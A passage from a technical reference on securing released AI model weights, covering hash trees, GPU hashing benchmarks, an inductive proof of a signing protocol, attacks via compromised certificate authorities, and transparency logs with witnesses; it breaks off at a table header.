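Hashing each shard gives P 140 digests of 32 bytes each, or 4,480 bytes in all, which fit easily in a manifest. Smaller chunks give too many digests to list conveniently, so P can combine them in a hash tree (Merkle tree).

Let H be the hash function and let c1, c2, c3 and c4 be the chunks of a file. The lowest level of the tree contains the digests H(c1), H(c2), H(c3) and H(c4). The next level joins neighbouring digests in pairs and hashes each pair, and so on until a single digest, the root, remains:

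root = H( H( H(c1) ‖ H(c2) ) ‖ H( H(c3) ‖ H(c4) ) )

The symbol ‖ means that one string follows directly after the other. P signs only the root.

The short root of a tall tree protects the file about as well as a digest of the whole file does. If an attacker changes c3 and the root stays the same, the old and new inputs to H differ at the bottom of the path from c3 to the root, but the outputs are equal at the top. Somewhere along that path, H must have returned the same digest for two different inputs, which is a collision and should be infeasible to find. The same argument applies to any byte of any chunk, so an attacker who can alter a file without changing its root can also find a collision in H. The term ε(hash) in the bound for P's release can therefore stay as it is, apart from the small effort of searching the tree for the collision.

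The argument assumes that both trees have the same shape. Otherwise an attacker could present the 64-byte string H(c1) ‖ H(c2) as a single-chunk file, which would have the same root as the original two-chunk file. This file would be useless as a model, but it would make the theorem false. To prevent this, P can include the file's length and the chunk size in the signed statement, or the hashing software can put one marker in front of chunks and another in front of pairs of digests. Signer and verifier need the same chunk size in any case, because a different size gives a different root.

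With chunks of 8,192 bytes, the 140 GB model has about 17.1 million chunks. The upper levels of the tree add about 1.1 GB of hashing, less than 1% of the total. If P later changes one chunk, its software has to recompute only that chunk's digest and the 25 digests above it.

### Measured costs on graphics processors

A graphics processor (GPU) can hash thousands of chunks at once, and the weights have to be loaded onto it anyway before the model can run. *Sentry*, by Andrew Gan and Zahra Ghodsi of Purdue University, builds a hash tree on the GPU over chunks of 8,192 bytes. The main tests compared Sentry on an NVIDIA RTX A6000 with 48 GB of memory with Python's standard hashing library on a 64-core AMD processor. The models tested ranged from ResNet152, an image classifier with 60 million parameters, to GPT2-XL, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters that took up 8.6 GB.

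The processor needed up to 26 seconds to hash GPT2-XL, depending on the hash function. At the slowest rate, the 140 GB model would take about seven minutes. With SHA3, a newer hash function, the best GPU method was 269 times as fast as the processor. With SHA-256, it was at most 30 times as fast on the same GPU, because modern processors have special instructions for SHA-256. On an A100, a data-centre GPU, the SHA-256 speedup reached 52 times for GPT2-XL.

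Part of this gain comes from the tree, not the GPU. Gan and Ghodsi explain that the baseline hashes the model in sequence, so it makes little use of the processor's 64 cores. A fairer test would let those cores hash the same tree, and with SHA-256 they might come close to the RTX A6000's speed. The results also don't cover today's large models. GPT2-XL is about one-sixteenth the size of the 140 GB model, which would not fit in that GPU's memory.

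The fastest method needed only 54 MB of extra memory for GPT2-XL, whereas a simpler one that first copied all the weights into one block needed an extra 8.6 GB. Signing was fast, taking about 9 milliseconds with a single digest for the model and 38 milliseconds for ResNet152 when the statement listed a digest for each of its 932 layers. Such a list can be useful after fine-tuning because it shows which layers have changed.

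Sentry also signs on the GPU, which requires copying the private key there and rules out a hardware key that never leaves its device. Signing takes only milliseconds, so P could compute the digests on the GPU and sign them elsewhere.

Sentry offers a second method, lattice hashing, which adds the digests of the chunks together instead of arranging them in a tree. The software can then add them in any order and quickly update the total. The proof for hash trees does not cover this method, because an attacker can look for a set of altered chunks whose digests add up to the right total, without finding a collision between two chunks. To resist that search, a sum needs a much longer digest than a tree does, but Sentry's sums are 64 bytes long, the same length as an ordinary 512-bit digest.

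Sentry hashes the weights after they reach the GPU, so it can detect changes made on C's disk after the download. But a program has to open the model file first, and if the file is a malicious pickle, its code runs before Sentry computes the first digest.

In *Scalable GPU-Based Integrity Verification for Large Machine Learning Models*, Spoczynski and Melara (2025) describe software written at Intel Labs to hash models that do not fit in a GPU's memory. It loads one chunk, hashes it, keeps the digest and frees the memory for the next chunk, then builds a hash tree from all the digests. They state that this cuts the time for a 100 GB model from minutes to seconds, but they do not give a measured time or specify the machine.

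Their estimates for ordinary processors are also hard to reconcile. They expect SHA-256 to take several minutes for 100 GB, but 50 to 100 hours for 10,000 models of 50 GB each. The second estimate implies a speed of 1.4 to 2.8 GB per second, at which 100 GB would take 36 to 72 seconds. They also promise less than a millisecond per gigabyte on the GPU. That might be possible for weights already in GPU memory, but they put the speed of the connection between processor and GPU at 32 GB per second, so transferring the 140 GB model would take more than four seconds.

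The two researchers also want to stop an attacker from swapping the weights after a model is checked but before it is used. Their sample code for PyTorch, a common machine-learning framework, doesn't prevent this. It reads the file to hash it, then opens it again to load the model, so an attacker with access to the disk could replace the file in between.

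## An inductive proof that accepted weights are authentic

P's release protocol is small enough to prove correct on paper. The proof below uses the inductive method, which Lawrence Paulson developed in the 1990s with the proof assistant Isabelle. Isabelle is a program that checks every step of a proof and fills in many steps itself. The inductive method treats a protocol as a set of rules for adding one event to a history. To prove that something never happens, a researcher shows that no rule can make it happen for the first time.

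The five rules, the theorem and the proof for P's release were written for this reference. They follow Paulson's definitions closely, but nobody has checked them by machine.

### Messages, traces and the spy

Paulson builds every message from seven kinds of expression:

- Agent A, the name of a participant;
- Number n, a value that an attacker could guess, such as a version number;
- Nonce N, a random value too long to guess;
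- Key K, a cryptographic key;
- Hash X, the digest of the message X;
- ⟨X, Y⟩, two messages joined together;
- Crypt K X, the message X encrypted or signed with the key K.

Every key K has an inverse K⁻¹ that decrypts what K encrypts. P's private key priv(P) and public key pub(P) are inverses of each other. P signs X by encrypting it with priv(P), written Crypt priv(P) X. Anyone can decrypt the signature with pub(P), so signing X does not keep it secret.

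Two expressions are equal only if they have the same form and the same contents. Blanqui explains in *An Isabelle formalization of protocol-independent secrecy with an application to e-commerce* that different messages therefore always have different digests, and nobody can mistake an agent's name for a key. But this rule also means the theory cannot represent operations that cancel out, such as exclusive-or, where applying the same key twice gives back the original message.

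A trace is a list of events. The event Says A B X means A tries to send X to B, and Notes A X means A stores X privately. B may never receive X, and if B does, B cannot tell who sent it. The number of agents is unlimited, and they can take part in any number of protocol runs at once.

One agent is the Dolev–Yao attacker, whom Paulson calls the spy. The spy sees all messages and every note that a compromised agent stores. Let seen(t) be everything the spy has seen by the end of trace t, including the public keys and the compromised agents' private keys it held at the start.

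### The operators parts, analz and synth

Three operators describe what a set of messages contains and what someone could do with it. The operator parts takes every message to pieces and opens every encryption, whether or not the key is available. It does not look inside a digest:

```
parts { Crypt K (Nonce N) } = { Crypt K (Nonce N), Nonce N }
parts { Hash (Nonce N) }    = { Hash (Nonce N) }
```

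The key K is used to produce Crypt K X but does not count as a part of it.

The operator analz also takes messages to pieces, but it opens an encryption only with a key that it has found:

```
analz { Crypt K (Nonce N) }            = { Crypt K (Nonce N) }
analz { Crypt K (Nonce N), Key K⁻¹ }  = { Crypt K (Nonce N), Key K⁻¹, Nonce N }
```

The operator synth builds new messages. It can use any agent name or number, but only those nonces and keys that are already in the set:

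```
synth { Nonce N, Key K }  contains Hash (Nonce N) and Crypt K (Nonce N)
synth { Nonce N }         contains Hash (Nonce N) but not Crypt K (Nonce N)
```

The spy can send any message in synth(analz(seen(t))). It takes apart everything it has seen, as far as its keys allow, and builds new messages from the pieces.

The operator parts exaggerates what the spy can learn, but it is easier to reason with. The parts of two sets together are just the parts of each. This fails for analz, because a key in one set may open a message in the other. Paulson proved more than 110 laws about these operators in Isabelle. The proof for P's release needs four of them, which hold for any set of messages S:

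1. Everything in analz S is also in parts S.
2. If a key is in synth S, it was already in S.
3. If Crypt K X is in synth S, then either Crypt K X was already in S or the key K was.
4. If X is in synth(analz S), then every part of X is in synth(analz S) or in parts S.

Law 3 is the symbolic form of unforgeability, meaning that without the private key, the spy can only copy existing signatures. Kristof Teichel, a doctoral student at Germany's metrology institute, discussed it with Paulson on the Isabelle mailing list in 2018. Teichel had been stuck on authenticity proofs until he tried assuming a lemma of this kind. Paulson replied that his own proofs work because synth and analz cannot generate nonces or keys, so the spy cannot either.

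### The release protocol in five rules

To keep the formulas short, let a single file W stand for the four files of P's release. A file is a string of bits, which can be read as a very large number, so W is a Number. The spy can therefore produce any file, even weights that P has not released yet. This overstates the spy's power, but it does no harm because authenticity does not depend on keeping the weights secret. Treating W as a Number also excludes one real accident, in which P leaves its private key in the release folder and publishes it with the weights.

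The model's name n and version v are also Numbers. Two abbreviations stand for the signed objects:

```
cert(P, K)       =  Crypt priv(CA) ⟨Agent P, Key K⟩
sig(P, n, v, d)  =  Crypt priv(P) ⟨n, v, d⟩
```

The first is a certificate that binds the name P to the key K. The second is P's signature on a manifest with the digest d. The following rules define all possible traces:

1. *Start.* The empty list is a trace.
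2. *Spy.* If t is a trace and X is in synth(analz(seen(t))), then for any agent B, the event Says Spy B X may extend t.
3. *Certify.* If t is a trace and P is any agent, then Says CA P cert(P, pub(P)) may extend t.
4. *Release.* If t is a trace in which someone has sent P the certificate cert(P, pub(P)), then for any n, v, W and B, the event Says P B ⟨W, sig(P, n, v, Hash W), cert(P, pub(P))⟩ may extend t.
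5. *Accept.* If t is a trace that contains an event Says A C ⟨W, Crypt K⁻¹ ⟨n, v, d⟩, cert(P, K)⟩, and d = Hash W, then Notes C ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩ may extend t.

The Accept rule combines the verifier's checks of the certificate, the signature and the digest. It uses K rather than pub(P) because C does not independently know P's key. It also places no condition on the sender A, because C cannot tell who that is.

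The rules allow events but don't require them. The CA may certify anyone, including the spy, under their own name. P may release any file, including one with a backdoor. The hub H needs no rule of its own because the rules for the spy already cover what H can do.

Before proving anything, it is worth checking that C can accept a release at all. Paulson (2022), in *Verifying cryptographic protocols, II*, recommends this because a protocol that cannot run satisfies every safety property trivially. If the Release rule put the signature before the certificate and the Accept rule expected the opposite order, no honest release would ever pass. The rules above allow this trace, shown in order of time:

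```
Says CA P  cert(P, pub(P))
Says P C   ⟨W, sig(P, n, v, Hash W), cert(P, pub(P))⟩
Notes C    ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩
```

The method can't prove that C will eventually receive a release, because the spy can block every message.

### The theorem and its lemmas

*Theorem.* Let t be a trace in which neither the CA nor P is compromised. If t contains the event Notes C ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩, then for some agent B it also contains the event Says P B ⟨W, sig(P, n, v, Hash W), cert(P, pub(P))⟩.

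In words, if C accepts W as version v of P's model n, then P signed W under that name and version. The theorem covers any number of publishers, consumers and releases, with any number of other agents compromised. It does not guarantee that v is the latest version, so C may accept an old release that the spy replays.

The proof is by induction. To prove that every natural number has a property, one shows that 0 has it and that n + 1 has it whenever n does. Here the empty trace corresponds to 0, and each of the other four rules corresponds to the step from n to n + 1. The proof needs three lemmas.

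*Key lemma.* If agent A is uncompromised, then priv(A) is never in parts(seen(t)).

- Start: the spy knows only public keys and the private keys of compromised agents. The model assumes that no two of these keys coincide, so priv(A) is not among them.
- Certify: the certificate contains a name and a public key. The CA signs with priv(CA), but this key is not a part of the result.
- Release: the message contains a file, two numbers, a digest and a certificate. None of them has a private key as a part.
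- Accept: C's note repeats items from a message that the spy has already seen.
- Spy: suppose the spy's new message X has priv(A) as a part. By law 4, priv(A) is in synth(analz(seen(t))) or in parts(seen(t)). In the former case, law 2 puts it in analz(seen(t)), and law 1 then puts it in parts(seen(t)). Either way priv(A) was a part of the earlier traffic, which contradicts the assumption that the lemma held for t.

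*Certificate lemma.* If the CA is uncompromised and cert(A, K) is in parts(seen(t)), then K = pub(A).

At the start, the spy has keys but no certificates. The Certify rule creates only certificates with the right key. The Release rule passes on such a certificate and adds P's signature on the manifest. If the CA publishes a model, this signature also uses priv(CA), but it can't be mistaken for a certificate because the signed text begins with a number instead of an agent's name. The Accept rule adds nothing new to what the spy has seen.

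That leaves the Spy rule. If the spy's message contains a certificate that was not in earlier traffic, law 4 puts the certificate in synth(analz(seen(t))). By law 3, the spy must then have either found it in the traffic or held priv(CA). The first is impossible because the certificate is new, and the key lemma rules out the second. If the CA were compromised, the spy would have priv(CA) from the start and this step would fail.

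*Signature lemma.* If P is uncompromised and sig(P, n, v, d) is in parts(seen(t)), then t contains an event in which P releases some file W′ under the name n and version v, with d = Hash W′.

When P uses the Release rule, the new event is the one the lemma requires. When another publisher Q uses it, Q signs with priv(Q), and the result differs from any signature made with priv(P). A certificate has a different format from a manifest, so the Certify rule creates no manifest signatures even when P is the CA. The Accept rule again adds nothing new. Under the Spy rule, laws 3 and 4 imply that the spy could make a new signature by P only if it had priv(P), which the key lemma rules out.

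This lemma assumes that only P holds the signing key. Some protocols replace the signature with a message authentication code (MAC), which sender and receiver compute with a shared secret key. Jean Martina, who joined the exchange between Paulson and Teichel, explained that a MAC gives a weaker form of authentication that only the recipient can rely on. If P protected a public release with a MAC, every consumer would need the key and could forge releases that the others would accept.

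### The end of the proof and the role of the hash

Suppose t contains the event Notes C ⟨Agent P, n, v, W⟩. Only the Accept rule creates notes, so someone had already sent C a message that passed the three checks. It contained W, a certificate cert(P, K), and a manifest ⟨n, v, d⟩ signed with K⁻¹, where d = Hash W. Since the spy sees all messages, the parts of this message are in parts(seen(t)).

By the certificate lemma, K = pub(P), so the signature on the manifest was made with priv(P). By the signature lemma, P released some file W′ under n and v with d = Hash W′. Hence Hash W = Hash W′. The final step, which concludes that W = W′, is the only one that assumes hashing is collision-free.

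Without this assumption, the theorem would establish only that P signed the digest of W. No real hash function satisfies the assumption literally. SHA-256 has 2²⁵⁶ possible outputs and far more possible inputs, so some files must share a digest. Nobody knows how to find two such files, and the symbolic model simplifies this by assuming that none exist.

Each term in the computational bound at the beginning of this reference corresponds to one step of the proof. The term ε(CA signature) covers the Spy case of the certificate lemma, ε(P's signature) covers the Spy case of the signature lemma, and ε(hash) covers the final step from equal digests to equal files. The inductive proof shows that the protocol leaves no other way to deceive C.

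The proof also depends on formats being distinct. In the model, they are automatically distinct because Agent and Number are different kinds of expression. Real software handles only bytes, and a carelessly designed format might let an attacker pass off one signed object as another. In an OMS signature, the predicate type prevents this if the verifier checks it.

Paulson proved the security of a protocol by John Bull that lets a chain of agents obtain session keys from a server. The proof treated encryption as unbreakable. Ryan and Schneider then found an attack on the original design, which encrypted each session key by exclusive-or with a hash value and used each hash value twice. An eavesdropper could combine two encrypted keys to cancel the hash value, leaving the exclusive-or of the two session keys. Anyone who learned one session key could then work out the others. Paulson's proof remained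 correct but did not apply to that design, whose encryption was weak.

### What a failed proof reveals

When a protocol has a flaw, the induction cannot be completed, and the case that remains often describes an attack. In the Needham–Schroeder protocol, A and B send each other nonces encrypted with public keys so that each can confirm the other's presence. Paulson tried to prove in Isabelle that B's nonce stays secret when A and B are both uncompromised. The proof left a case in which A had started a run with a compromised agent, and B's reply had reached A as though it came from that agent. This case could not be contradicted because it was the attack that Lowe had already discovered. In Lowe's corrected protocol, B's reply includes B's name, which makes the same case contradictory.

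P's protocol fails in a similar way if the version number is outside the signature. Suppose P signs only ⟨n, d⟩, and C reads the version v from the folder name. The signature lemma then shows that P released the file under some version v′, but v′ need not equal v. The spy can easily exploit this by putting version 1's files in a folder labelled version 2 and sending them to C.

OMS has no version field yet, so the theorem holds for an ordinary OMS signature only in a weaker form that omits v. C learns that P signed these files but cannot rely on a version number shown next to them.

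### Paulson's analysis of TLS

*Inductive Analysis of the Internet Protocol TLS* (Paulson, 2019) applied the method to a protocol already in wide use. The paper first appeared in 1999 and covers TLS 1.0, which newer versions have since replaced. Its results include some that closely resemble the lemmas above.

In the handshake he modelled, a client A and a server B exchange nonces, and B sends a certificate. A chooses a random secret and sends it to B, encrypted with B's public key. Both sides compute their session keys from the secret and the nonces. A may also prove its identity by signing a digest of B's nonce, B's name and the secret. Finally, both sides confirm the details in "finished" messages.

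Paulson proved four main results:

- Every certificate in the traffic contains the right key for its name.
- If a signed message from A appears along with A's certificate, and A is uncompromised, then A sent the message and chose the secret.
- If A and B are both uncompromised, the spy never learns the secret.
- Both sides can detect tampering with the handshake, and they can safely resume an old session even if the spy has obtained its earlier session keys.

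The result about A's signature has the same form as the theorem for P. But A signs a nonce that B has just chosen, so a signature from an old session would not match a new one. C cannot get this assurance from P's manifest.

The result about certificates depends on Paulson's model, in which a single CA issues only correct certificates and they have no expiry dates. He called the resulting lemma "overly strong" but saw little point in adding false certificates, because B might be under the spy's control anyway. But a compromised B only represents a spy who holds B's real key. A false certificate would let the spy impersonate an honest B, and the theorems do not cover that case. The theorem for P needs the same assumption and includes it explicitly.

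The model also left out failure messages, encoding details and the Diffie–Hellman method of agreeing on a secret. Because it hashed selected items instead of whole messages, it was weaker than TLS itself, and the spy could remove A's signature from the handshake to make A appear unauthenticated. An error in an early version became apparent only when a proof failed. In the proof's final case, the spy completed a handshake by replaying an encrypted secret that it could not read. Paulson had assumed that whoever sent the encrypted secret knew it, and he corrected this by having A store the secret in a note.

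He warned that the worst modelling errors are those that make a theorem trivially true, for instance because a precondition can never hold. Such an error is easy to miss because the proof succeeds, whereas a failed proof would have drawn attention to it. The only remedy he offered was constant vigilance, especially when a result seems too good or too easy.

### The effort, and automatic tools

Paulson's TLS analysis took six weeks. He spent two of them reconstructing the abstract message exchange from the specification, which did not set it out. The model had fifteen rules, compared with six or seven for simpler protocols, and the complete proof ran in about three minutes on a 300 MHz computer. He found no attacks. Earlier, he had needed 30 hours for Needham–Schroeder and two weeks for Bull's protocol, including time spent extending the theory of messages.

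A machine-checked proof for P's release should be near the easy end of this range. All three of its lemmas use parts, and Paulson found such lemmas easy to prove. For one protocol, he needed only two commands to show that private keys stay secret. The long proofs are about secrets sent in messages, which require him to use analz and consider which keys the spy might hold. P's protocol has no such secrets. A researcher could also build on Paulson's proof scripts, which come with Isabelle, according to the University of Cambridge's *Verifying Security Protocols Using Isabelle*.

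Blanqui reduced the effort of secrecy proofs with a general theorem. It deals with the spy once, for all protocols, so the researcher only has to check that each protocol rule keeps the secret inside a suitable encryption. He reported that his proofs took much less time to develop than Paulson's direct proofs.

Paulson himself calls his inductive proofs "too labour intensive" and says that the field now relies almost entirely on fully automatic techniques. Two leading tools, Tamarin and ProVerif, work in the symbolic model and place no limit on the number of protocol runs, which is also true of the inductive method. Other tools exhaustively search a small system. Paulson's TLS paper describes one such search, by Mitchell, Shmatikov and Stern, that ran for eight hours without finding an attack but covered only two clients and one server.

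A Tamarin user writes rules much like the five above, each of which replaces some facts about the current state with others. Tamarin then searches for a proof of a given property or an attack on it. Hofmeier, Raguso and colleagues (2025), in *One For All*, note that this search may run forever, because no algorithm can decide every such question. ProVerif has the same limitation. Cheval, Moreira and Ryan (2023), in *Automatic verification of transparency protocols (extended version)*, find that ProVerif typically automates more than Tamarin, but Tamarin lets the user guide a proof when the automatic search fails. When ProVerif cannot prove a property, it can often construct a trace that violates the property.

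P's protocol has no loops or unusual cryptography, so either tool should be able to prove the theorem with little help. But a reader can follow the inductive proof and see which assumption each step uses. The automatic tools become more attractive as a protocol grows, because a researcher can change a rule and rerun the analysis.

Automated tools have also exposed gaps in published proofs. Hofmeier and colleagues used Tamarin to examine SANA, a protocol for checking the software on large numbers of devices, which its designers published in 2016 with a claimed security proof. Tamarin found attacks that gave the person checking the network a false picture of it. The attacks were possible because the designers had not stated certain assumptions about how the devices are set up. Once the researchers added those assumptions, Tamarin proved the security properties.

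The user still has to decide what the formal model includes. Certificate Transparency uses public logs to record the certificates CAs issue for websites. According to Cheval and colleagues, an earlier Tamarin proof represented its log as a trusted database shared by all participants, so it could not show what happens if the log's operator cheats. They modelled the log's hash tree in ProVerif, along with the proofs that an entry is present and that the log has only grown. They first proved the protocol secure for any log with certain properties, then proved that the hash tree has those properties. A researcher could divide the proof in the same way when adding Sigstore's log to the five rules for P.

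## When the certificate authority is compromised

The theorem about P's release assumes that the attacker controls neither the CA nor P. P can guard its own key, but P and C have to trust the CA to act properly. Suppose an attacker obtains the CA's private key while P's key stays safe. In the mathematical model, the CA joins the compromised agents, and the spy holds priv(CA) from the start.

### The attack trace and the lemma that fails

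The spy has a key pair of its own, pub(Spy) and priv(Spy). Let W* be an altered copy of P's weights. Two events are enough to deceive C:

```
Says Spy C  ⟨W*, Crypt priv(Spy) ⟨n, v, Hash W*⟩, cert(P, pub(Spy))⟩
Notes C     ⟨Agent P, n, v, W*⟩
```

The spy uses priv(CA) to sign a certificate that binds P's name to pub(Spy), then uses priv(Spy) to sign a manifest for W*. The Spy rule allows this message because the spy already has both private keys, and everything else in the message is a name, a number, a public key or a digest. The Accept rule allows C's note because all three checks succeed with K = pub(Spy). P takes no part and may never have released a version v.

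The certificate lemma fails. It states that every certificate for P in the traffic contains pub(P), but this certificate contains pub(Spy). The lemma's proof fails in the Spy case, which assumed that the spy did not have priv(CA). The key lemma and the signature lemma still hold for P, since P's private key is secret and nobody has forged P's signature. However, C can no longer rely on them, because C checked the manifest against pub(Spy) instead of pub(P).

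A CA can also cause this failure without losing its key, for instance if an impostor persuades it to certify the wrong key. A researcher can model this mistake by changing the Certify rule so that the CA may bind P's name to any key. The certificate lemma then fails in the Certify case instead.

Treitz (2026), in *Accountability in Certificate Transparency and Variants*, obtained a similar result for website certificates with Tamarin, which found two ways to break authenticity. A compromised CA can sign a false certificate itself, or a root CA can certify a bogus subordinate CA that does so. With both excluded, Tamarin proved authenticity. Web browsers trust hundreds of root CAs, and any one of them can cause this failure for any website. Anyone who uses AI models and accepts certificates from several CAs is exposed in the same way.

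### The login behind a Sigstore certificate

In Sigstore, the CA (Fulcio) issues a certificate to anyone who presents a valid token from an identity provider. An attacker can therefore get a false certificate for P in three ways:

- With Fulcio's private key, the attacker can sign certificates for any account at any provider.
- With control of the identity provider, the attacker can issue a token for P, and an honest Fulcio will certify the attacker's key. This works for every account at that provider.
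- With P's login, the attacker can obtain a genuine token, but only for P.

All three lead to the trace above. The certificate lemma now needs three assumptions instead of one, namely that Fulcio, the identity provider and P's account are uncompromised. The computational bound for P's release gains a term for the probability that someone takes over P's account. Cryptography cannot make that term small, because it depends on things like whether an employee of P falls for a phishing message.

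Okafor, Davis and Torres-Arias (2024), in *Context-Aware Trust Verification for Identity-Based Software Signing*, propose a system named DiVerify that asks for more evidence than one login. Their prototype can collect a GitHub login, proof that the signer holds a particular YubiKey (a hardware security key) and a fingerprint of the signer's device. Signing and checking work as follows:

1. The signing session gets a fresh random identifier.
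2. Each provider of evidence issues a claim about the signer that is tied to this identifier. A device fingerprint never changes, so a trusted component has to tie it to the session.
3. P's software bundles the claims with the public key for this release and signs the release.
4. C's verifier compares the claims with a policy that lists the evidence C requires for P.

The session identifier stops an attacker from combining today's stolen login with a hardware-key claim captured last month.

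Okafor and colleagues sketch a proof on paper that DiVerify enforces its policy. If the policy requires claims from k different providers and the attacker controls fewer than k, at least one claim must come from an honest provider, which would not have vouched for the attacker's session. The argument requires the providers to be independent, and two accounts linked to the same email address may not be. The protection also depends on the policy, since a stolen login is enough at DiVerify's lowest trust level, which requires only one identity claim. The next level also requires the hardware key.

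An attacker might instead tamper with the signing program, so that P logs in and uses the hardware key as usual but the program signs another file. The version of DiVerify that fits most easily into Sigstore does not prevent this. Two other versions run the signing software in a protected area of the processor and require hardware attestation that the software is genuine. Fulcio checks this attestation in one version, so C still depends on Fulcio, while in the other C's verifier checks it and no CA is needed. The paper does not analyze attacks by a dishonest CA.

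In the tests, signing took less than 0.4 seconds, and DiVerify added at most 28.5 KB to the stored signature, both of which are trivial for a file of many gigabytes. The policy is a greater burden, because C has to know which accounts and devices P uses and needs a trustworthy copy of the key that signs the policy. A policy may also offer alternatives, such as a hardware key or a known device, and an attacker only has to satisfy the easiest one.

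### Inclusion and consistency proofs

A transparency log instead exposes false certificates. It is a public list of the CA's certificates, and C rejects any certificate without proof that it is on the list. P can then search the list for certificates it did not request. Certificate Transparency does this for websites, and Rekor does it for Sigstore.

C and P should not have to trust the log's operator to leave old entries unchanged, so the operator arranges the entries in a hash tree and signs its root. Suppose the log has seven entries, e1 to e7. Let h1 be the digest of e1, let h12 be the digest of h1 and h2 joined, and let h14 and h57 be the digests covering entries 1 to 4 and 5 to 7. The root is H(h14 ‖ h57).

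An *inclusion proof* shows that an entry is in the log. For e4, the operator sends h3, h12 and h57, and C computes:

```
h4   = H(e4)
h34  = H(h3 ‖ h4)
h14  = H(h12 ‖ h34)
root = H(h14 ‖ h57)
```

If the result equals the signed root, e4 is in the log. A false proof would require a hash collision, for the same reason as in the hash tree over a model file.

A *consistency proof* shows that the operator has only added entries. Suppose P last looked at the log when it had three entries and kept the old root, H(h12 ‖ h3). The operator now sends h12, h3, h4 and h57, and P computes both roots from them:

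```
old root = H(h12 ‖ h3)
new root = H( H( h12 ‖ H(h3 ‖ h4) ) ‖ h57 )
```

If both results are correct, the first three entries have not changed, because h12 and h3 determine them and appear in both calculations.

These proofs stay short as the log grows. Each additional digest in an inclusion proof doubles the number of entries the tree can hold, so thirty 32-byte digests, or 960 bytes, are enough for 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) entries. A consistency proof is about the same size. Cheval and colleagues compare the tree with a hash list, in which each new digest covers one entry and the previous digest. An inclusion proof in a hash list has to contain every later entry, so the proof for an early entry would contain almost the whole log.

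### The weaker theorem

To use the log, C adds a condition to the Accept rule. The message must also contain a root r signed by the log's operator and a valid proof that the certificate is included under r. The following then holds even if the spy has the CA's key:

*Theorem with a log.* Suppose P is uncompromised and C accepts W as version v of P's model n. Then either P released W under that name and version, or the log with root r contains a certificate that binds P's name to a key that is not P's.

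C accepted a certificate cert(P, K), and the inclusion proof shows that the log contains it. If K = pub(P), the signature lemma applies as before, so P released W. If K is any other key, the certificate is the false entry that the theorem describes.

The log does not prevent the forgery, so C still accepts W* and may be running it before anyone notices the entry. Certificate Transparency has nonetheless exposed misconduct, including the issuance of several rogue certificates by the CA Symantec. Whether an entry exposes the attack on C depends on three conditions.

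C has to require the inclusion proof. Browsers instead accept a log operator's signed promise to add the certificate, typically within 24 hours, which a dishonest operator can break. Treitz found that no major browser checks inclusion itself, for reasons of efficiency and privacy. Asking the operator for a proof would reveal which website the user is visiting. A Sigstore bundle already contains the proof, so C can check it without contacting the log.

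Someone also has to watch the log and know which entries are genuine. Sigstore makes a new key for every release, so P has to keep a record of its own signatures to recognize a false one. Privacy features can make monitoring harder. *Speranza* (Merrill, Torres-Arias and colleagues, 2023) hides the signer's email address in the certificate because many open-source developers don't want to publish theirs. The paper acknowledges that signers can then no longer monitor every use of their identity.

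Outsiders cannot independently tell a false entry from a genuine one that P now denies. Treitz's analysis assumes that the monitor, which searches the log, learns the truth from the website's owner, but a publisher who regretted a release could claim that the certificate was forged. Even an honest P may not know whom to blame, because a stolen login and a dishonest Fulcio can leave the same kind of entry in Sigstore's log.

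Finally, P and C have to be looking at the same log.

### Split views and witnesses

The operator of a log can keep two versions of it. Suppose the first six entries are the same in both, and the seventh is a harmless certificate in version A and the spy's false certificate for P in version B. The operator signs both roots and proceeds as follows:

1. The spy sends C the altered weights, the false certificate, the root of B and an inclusion proof under that root. C's checks succeed.
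2. P asks for the latest root and receives the root of A, with a proof that A extends the log P saw last time. P's check succeeds too.
3. P reads every entry in A and finds nothing wrong.

The theorem still holds, because the log whose root C saw does contain the false certificate. P was reading a different log. Consistency proofs don't reveal the deception because each party compares new roots only with those it has already seen. C may have no earlier root to compare if it checks one bundle and doesn't keep the root. If P and C exchanged roots, they would have two different signed roots for logs of seven entries, which would prove that the operator had cheated.

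Independent witnesses can make this comparison for them. A witness stores the last root it signed and requests a consistency proof from the operator before it signs a new one. An honest witness that has signed the root of A will never sign the root of B, because no proof can show that B extends A. C and P reject any root that too few witnesses have signed.

The number of signatures they should require can be calculated. Let there be m witnesses, of whom f are dishonest, and let C and P require k signatures on a root. To show them two incompatible versions, the operator needs 2k signatures in total. Each dishonest witness can sign both roots, but each honest one signs at most one, so the operator can collect no more than 2f + (m − f) = m + f. A split view is therefore impossible if

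2k > m + f

With five witnesses and a threshold of four, the operator would need eight signatures for a split view. Even with two dishonest witnesses, it can get only seven. With a threshold of three, one dishonest witness would be enough. But the higher threshold also means that C cannot check a new release if two of the five witnesses are offline.

The operator can also give P an old root with the required signatures and pretend that the log has not grown. P can counter this by sending the witnesses a nonce and asking them to sign it together with the latest root they know. Cheval and colleagues have verified transparent decryption, a protocol that includes this step and ensures that nobody can decrypt a person's data without leaving a record. The parties that hold the decryption keys store the latest root, accept a new one only with a consistency proof, and sign a nonce and the stored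 root on request. The verification assumes that these parties are honest but does not assume that the log's operator is.

### What the automated proofs cover

*Automated Verification of Accountability in Security Protocols* (2018) contains an early Tamarin analysis of Certificate Transparency, with one CA, one log and two honest auditors. It proves that the auditors can hold the CA responsible for false certificates in the log and the log operator responsible for showing the auditors different entries. In the model it builds on, a cheating operator always shows the entry to the first auditor and hides it from the second. The paper extends this model to let the operator choose what to show. Tamarin verified the two models in 41 and 50 seconds.

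These proofs were quick partly because they treated the log as a trusted shared database, the simplification that Cheval and colleagues criticized. The analysis used only placeholders for the inclusion and consistency proofs, so it could not establish whether real ones would catch a cheating operator.

The ProVerif analysis by Cheval and colleagues fills this gap. It rests on seven properties of a log, of which three matter most here:

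- If an inclusion proof is valid, the entry is in the log.
- If an entry is in a log, it is also in every later log that a consistency proof connects to it.
- Two logs with the same root have the same entries.

ProVerif proved all seven properties for hash lists and for hash trees. It then proved the security of Certificate Transparency and transparent decryption using only these properties, so the proofs would also apply to any other data structure that has them. The hash-tree proofs, split over five files, took less than a second per file, and the protocol proofs took less than two seconds.

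Cheval and colleagues write that a log does not need to be trusted because anyone can verify its output, but Treitz concludes that plain Certificate Transparency does need an honest log. The two claims address different questions. The ProVerif proof shows that a certificate is in the log whose root the browser has checked. According to Treitz, the proof assumes a single log and has the browser do the monitoring, so it includes no separate monitor that could receive a different version of the log.

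Treitz's own model gives the CA, the log operators and the monitor separate roles, and each can be dishonest. The property that Treitz tests is accountability, which means that the participants can identify everyone who caused a violation and never blame an innocent party. The table shows whom they have to trust for this under plain Certificate Transparency and two extensions:

| Mechanism | To identify a dishonest CA | To identify an operator who hides entries |
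|---|---|---|
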